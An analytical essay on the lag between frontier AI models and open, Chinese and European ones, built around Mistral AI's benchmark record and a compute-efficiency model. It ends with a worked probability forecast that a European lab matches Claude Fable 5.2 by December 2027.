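The most important difference in the table is between public and private benchmarks. Makers of open models seem to optimise harder for public tests, so lags measured on those tests are probably too short. These lags also leave out models that the leading labs have built but not released, such as Gopher, which DeepMind took a long time to disclose.

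Comparisons across years are even harder, because no single set of benchmarks suits both old and new models. Raschka used a version of Artificial Analysis's index designed for comparisons over time. Instead, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, divides the history into eras. It judges Llama 2 70B, which it calls the first open model to approach the frontier, on four benchmarks that were important in mid-2023.

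None of these measurements shows the gap between open and closed models shrinking steadily to zero. By Epoch AI's reckoning, the average lag of open models from the start of 2023 to October 2025 was three months, slightly less than in 2026. Mozilla's figures, reported in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, show that closed models led by 8 percentage points in January 2024 and by almost nothing in February 2025, before their lead grew again to 3.3 points. Over roughly the same period, the price of using a model of about GPT-4's quality fell 50-fold, from $20 to $0.40 per million tokens, but the leading closed models stayed ahead.

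### Why a level gets cheap while the gap remains

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* how both can happen. Better chips and methods let a developer get more performance from each dollar. A given level of performance then costs less, so more developers can afford it (the access effect). The same budget also buys a better model (the performance effect). The biggest spenders benefit from the performance effect too, so they move ahead while others reach their old level.

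Suppose that a model's score depends on spending and efficiency according to

score = 10 × log₁₀(spending in millions of dollars × efficiency)

and that efficiency rises tenfold every two years. Three developers keep their budgets constant.

| Year | Cost of scoring 20 | Developer with $100 million | Developer with $10 million | Developer with $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 20 | 10 | 0 |
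| 2 | $10 million | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | $1 million | 40 | 30 | 20 |

The cost of reaching a score of 20 falls a hundredfold in four years, and even the smallest developer reaches it. But the middle developer stays ten points and two years behind the largest. If the largest steadily raises its spending to $1 billion by year 4, it scores 50, and the middle developer is then 20 points and two years and eight months behind.

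In this example, when budgets stay constant,

lag in years = log(ratio of budgets) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

By the standard estimates, methods improve 2.8-fold a year and chips 1.49-fold, for a combined 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, a lab with a twentieth of the leader's budget should be 2.1 years behind. Most measured lags are much shorter, so the followers' advantages that Scher described, such as training on stronger models' outputs, must make a large difference.

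Pilz and colleagues describe conditions under which followers catch up, such as a performance ceiling. Programs recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so further spending brought almost no improvement and everyone else could reach the same level. Something similar may be true of simplifying an official letter, where a better model soon makes no difference to the reader. In contests such as financial trading, however, whoever has a slightly better model can take most of the reward.

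Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that the weakest part of the basic model is its assumption that every developer gets the same efficiency gains. OpenAI explained in 2019 how it built GPT-2 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4's design. Large developers also hire more researchers and may design their own chips. All of this would widen the gap between them and smaller developers. Releasing a strong model's weights narrows it, because others can then use a model they couldn't have afforded to train.

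### Two tests of the argument

This account fits the end of 2023 well, when GPT-3.5's level was common but GPT-4's was not. According to Epoch AI's table, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and the Chinese start-up 01.AI released models in the second half of the year that scored within two points of GPT-3.5 Turbo's November score of 117.9. GPT-4, released in March, scored 126.0. Anthropic passed that score with Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024, nearly a year later, and Mistral AI did so 16 months after GPT-4's release.

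Mistral's later models are a second test. The lags below use the release dates and central scores in the same table, except that Mixtral's lag starts from the release of ChatGPT.

| Mistral model | Release | Score | First leading model at that level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 117.7 | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | 12 months |
| Large | February 2024 | 121.1 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 11 months |
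| Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.6 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 3 months |
| Large 2, updated | November 2024 | 128.9 | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6 months |
| Medium 3 | May 2025 | 135.4 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 8 months |

Mistral AI caught up considerably in 2024, though perhaps less than the table suggests. The table has no score for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. If that version was already as good as Large 2, Large 2's lag was almost nine months. Medium 3's score is also uncertain, and its range of 126 to 140 corresponds to a lag of 5 to 14 months.

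The improvement took a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral AI trained Large 2 with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as its estimate for GPT-4 and 27 times its speculative figure for Mixtral. Large 2 scored 1.6 points more than GPT-4, which is little sign of the 10- to 100-fold efficiency advantage that the founders had promised. In June 2024, Alibaba came within 0.3 points of GPT-4 with a seventh of the compute.

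Medium 3 soon fell from near the top of the rankings. Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3* ranks it 25th of 115 models at its release in May 2025, but now 157th of 248. It scores 133 in the current edition of the index, and the best model scores 173.

Mistral AI released Large 3 in December 2025. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* describes it as a mixture-of-experts model with 675 billion parameters, over 14 times as many as Mixtral, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The company disclosed nothing about the training data.

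Mistral AI's newest large model is Large 4. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gave it 26 points on the Intelligence Index in late October 2026. A few weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Artificial Analysis changed its method during the autumn, so these scores may come from different editions of the index. Even so, the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 had 53 points on a previous edition, about twice Large 4's score. Mistral AI now seems well behind the best Chinese lab as well as the American ones.

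These scores don't allow a comparison with 2023 because the tests have become harder. Mistral Medium 3.5 has 5 points on the current index, fewer than GPT-3.5 Turbo's 8.3 on last year's, though the newer model is certainly not worse.

### Whether Europe can stay close

People who expect Europe to keep up can point to China. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI gives it 148.2 points, slightly more than xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch speculatively estimates used 86 times as much compute. It also beats OpenAI's GPT-4.5, from early 2025, by more than ten points with a sixty-fifth of the compute. Good methods and data can evidently replace a lot of hardware.

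The 13,800 GPUs planned for Mistral AI's site near Paris would be enough for a run of that size. At 40% utilisation, they could perform 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, even if they were no faster than H100s. At the same rate, the estimated compute used for GPT-5 would take 140 days. A European lab could also learn from the open Chinese models, or train on their outputs where the licence allows it.

The opposing view is that final training runs are the wrong measure. The same Paris chips would take almost three years to supply the estimated compute used for Grok 4, and a leading lab also needs capacity to run thousands of experiments and serve its customers. Europe has about 5% of the world's AI computing capacity, which its labs must share with every other user on the continent.

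Copying may also become harder. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that American labs now hide more of their models' reasoning. Together with tighter rules on renting chips, this could increase the Chinese lag from between three and six months to about nine. The chip rules aren't aimed at Europe, but European labs would lose the same source of training data, and the open Chinese models they learn from would arrive later.

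Money adds to the leaders' advantage. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". Customers pay for those tasks, and the revenue funds the next model. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed labs could pull further ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. Mistral AI has far fewer users than those labs.

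AI-assisted research could make the advantage compound. Pilz and colleagues suggested in 2023 that if models become good enough to improve chips and algorithms, the labs with the best models and the most compute could use more and better automated researchers. METR's finding that models are improving quickly at AI research gives this concern some empirical support. A follower would also benefit from automated researchers, but it would have fewer of them and they would be less capable.

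The evidence favours the first view for any fixed level and the second for parity with the frontier. Moonshot's results show that a shortage of chips doesn't by itself force a lab to fall a year behind. Something else must therefore also explain why Mistral AI trails Moonshot, such as fewer experienced researchers, less training on other models' outputs, or a decision to spend on products. Some of these are easier to change than Europe's share of the world's chips. But none of the measured lags suggests that a follower can catch up completely through efficiency alone, because the leaders can adopt most of the same improvements.

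### The dispute over a European frontier model

The case for a European frontier effort became stronger in June 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). A European hospital or ministry that had built a service on either model would have had to replace that model for 19 days because of a decision in which no European government had a say.

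Supporters also point out that the largest developers usually discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, as Pilz and colleagues note. A continent without such a developer depends on foreign companies for early warning of, for example, a model that can find and exploit software flaws. Mistral AI argues in its policy proposals that Europe can support frontier companies by speeding up visas, public procurement and access to capital. It calls the fragmentation of European markets the continent's "Achilles' heel". Mistral AI would profit from these measures, but it is also well placed to describe the problem because it has to deal with more than two dozen national systems.

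Opponents reply that a frontier model is expensive insurance. An organisation that loses access to the best American model can switch to an open one three to six months behind, a gap that hardly matters for many tasks. No government can recall weights that someone has already downloaded. A European frontier lab would also still depend on Nvidia's chips, which American export controls cover.

The open alternative also takes a lot of hardware to run. Tom's Hardware reports that Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla's recommended set-up uses at least 64 accelerators. The best open model that fits on a single GPU was 23 points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index at the time. Europe therefore needs enough data centres to run a large model, whoever trained it.

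The June order supports that kind of preparation more clearly than a race for the frontier. A year-old model would have kept most services running for 19 days. The argument for a frontier lab depends on a much longer cut-off, or on the newest models being so valuable that a year's delay ruins a company or endangers a country. If AI research accelerates as some expect, the newest models may soon be that valuable, but catching up would also be hardest then.

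It is also hard to know when Europe would be close enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that people in Washington who wanted a bigger lead over China couldn't say how big it should be. Qian argues that they often mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Europeans can make the same mistake about themselves, for instance by counting the gigafactories as an achievement when they are still only planned.

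### Wording a question about catching up

A forecasting question can be about inputs, such as the size of a training run, or about results. Metaculus, a forecasting site, has asked about Chinese labs' training runs. Such questions help track the effect of chip controls but are a poor measure of who is catching up. If a question required 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, GPT-4.5 would qualify on Epoch AI's estimate and Kimi K2.5 would fall short by a factor of 17, although Kimi K2.5 is the better model. The answer may also depend on an outsider's rough estimate of the compute.

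A question about results should compare both models in the same edition of a named index and specify whether a statistical tie is enough. Epoch AI's lags of four and six months come from the same data, so a question with a five-month limit could resolve either way. The question should also specify whether a preview counts and which reasoning setting the tester must use, since Large 4 scores 26 points on its high setting but 23 on its medium one.

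Forecasts based on trend lines need particular care. Doubleword's *Prediction* forecast that a developer would release an open model at the frontier on 3 December 2026. That day, Raschka measured Claude Fable 5.2 at 368 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 337, so the forecast was wrong. There was reason to doubt it in Doubleword's own data, where open models' lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but their average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months.

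Extrapolating from Mozilla's figures would be the same mistake. Mozilla calculated that the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models, starting 4.4 months behind, would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. That has not happened in nearly four years of measured lags, so a forecaster should start by assuming a roughly constant lag and require good evidence before moving far from it.

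### A worked forecast

Consider this question:

> By 3 December 2027, will a European lab release a model that scores at least as high as Claude Fable 5.2 in the same edition of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index? The lab must have its headquarters in Europe and no controlling owner elsewhere, and it must have pre-trained the model itself.

Mistral AI's record provides a first base rate. The company took 12 months and 11 days to match GPT-3.5 and 16 months to pass GPT-4. On Epoch AI's central scores, it then passed Claude 3 Opus in five months, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo in seven, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in ten and a half, and GPT-4o in just under twelve. It therefore succeeded within a year in four of six attempts, or 67%. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a common correction for small samples, gives 63%.

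This is too optimistic for late 2026. All four successes come from just three Mistral releases, and the models they passed came out before OpenAI's first reasoning models. Large 4's low score also suggests Mistral has fallen further behind since then.

A better estimate starts from the lag that the best European lab will have at the deadline. If it is less than 12 months, the lab will have matched Claude Fable 5.2, ignoring the short time between that model's release and 3 December 2026. Suppose the lag has a median of m months and that its logarithm follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.42. With a median of 14 months, this gives an 80% range of 8 to 24 months. The probability of a lag under 12 months is

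Φ(ln(12 / m) / 0.42)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table then deducts a tenth for the chance that the lab keeps its best model private, that nobody tests it in time, or that a foreign company takes over the lab.

| Assumption | Median lag | Lag under 12 months | After deduction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral AI or a rival returns to roughly the lags of 2024–25 | 9 months | 75% | 68% | 25% |
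| The best European lab stays about as far behind as Large 4 seems to be | 14 months | 36% | 32% | 45% |
| Compute and AI-assisted research widen the gap | 20 months | 11% | 10% | 30% |

The weighted average is 34%. The medians and weights are judgements, and the 14-month figure is the least certain because it is based on Large 4's score rather than a measured lag. Reducing it to 11 months would raise the forecast to 44%.

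Changing the definition would affect the probability more than refining the arithmetic would. If Google DeepMind counted as European, the probability would be above 90%. If the lab could build on someone else's weights, about 80% would be reasonable. An open model should match Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-2027, which would leave the lab several months to adapt it.

A 1% forecast is more reasonable for parity with whichever model leads on 3 December 2027, under the original definition of a European lab. Epoch AI classifies every frontier model since 2023 as American, and the calculation above gives practically no chance of a lag under one month. A European lab that is further behind than the Chinese ones would not catch up even if American companies deliberately slowed down. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, whom Qian quotes, argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over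 China.
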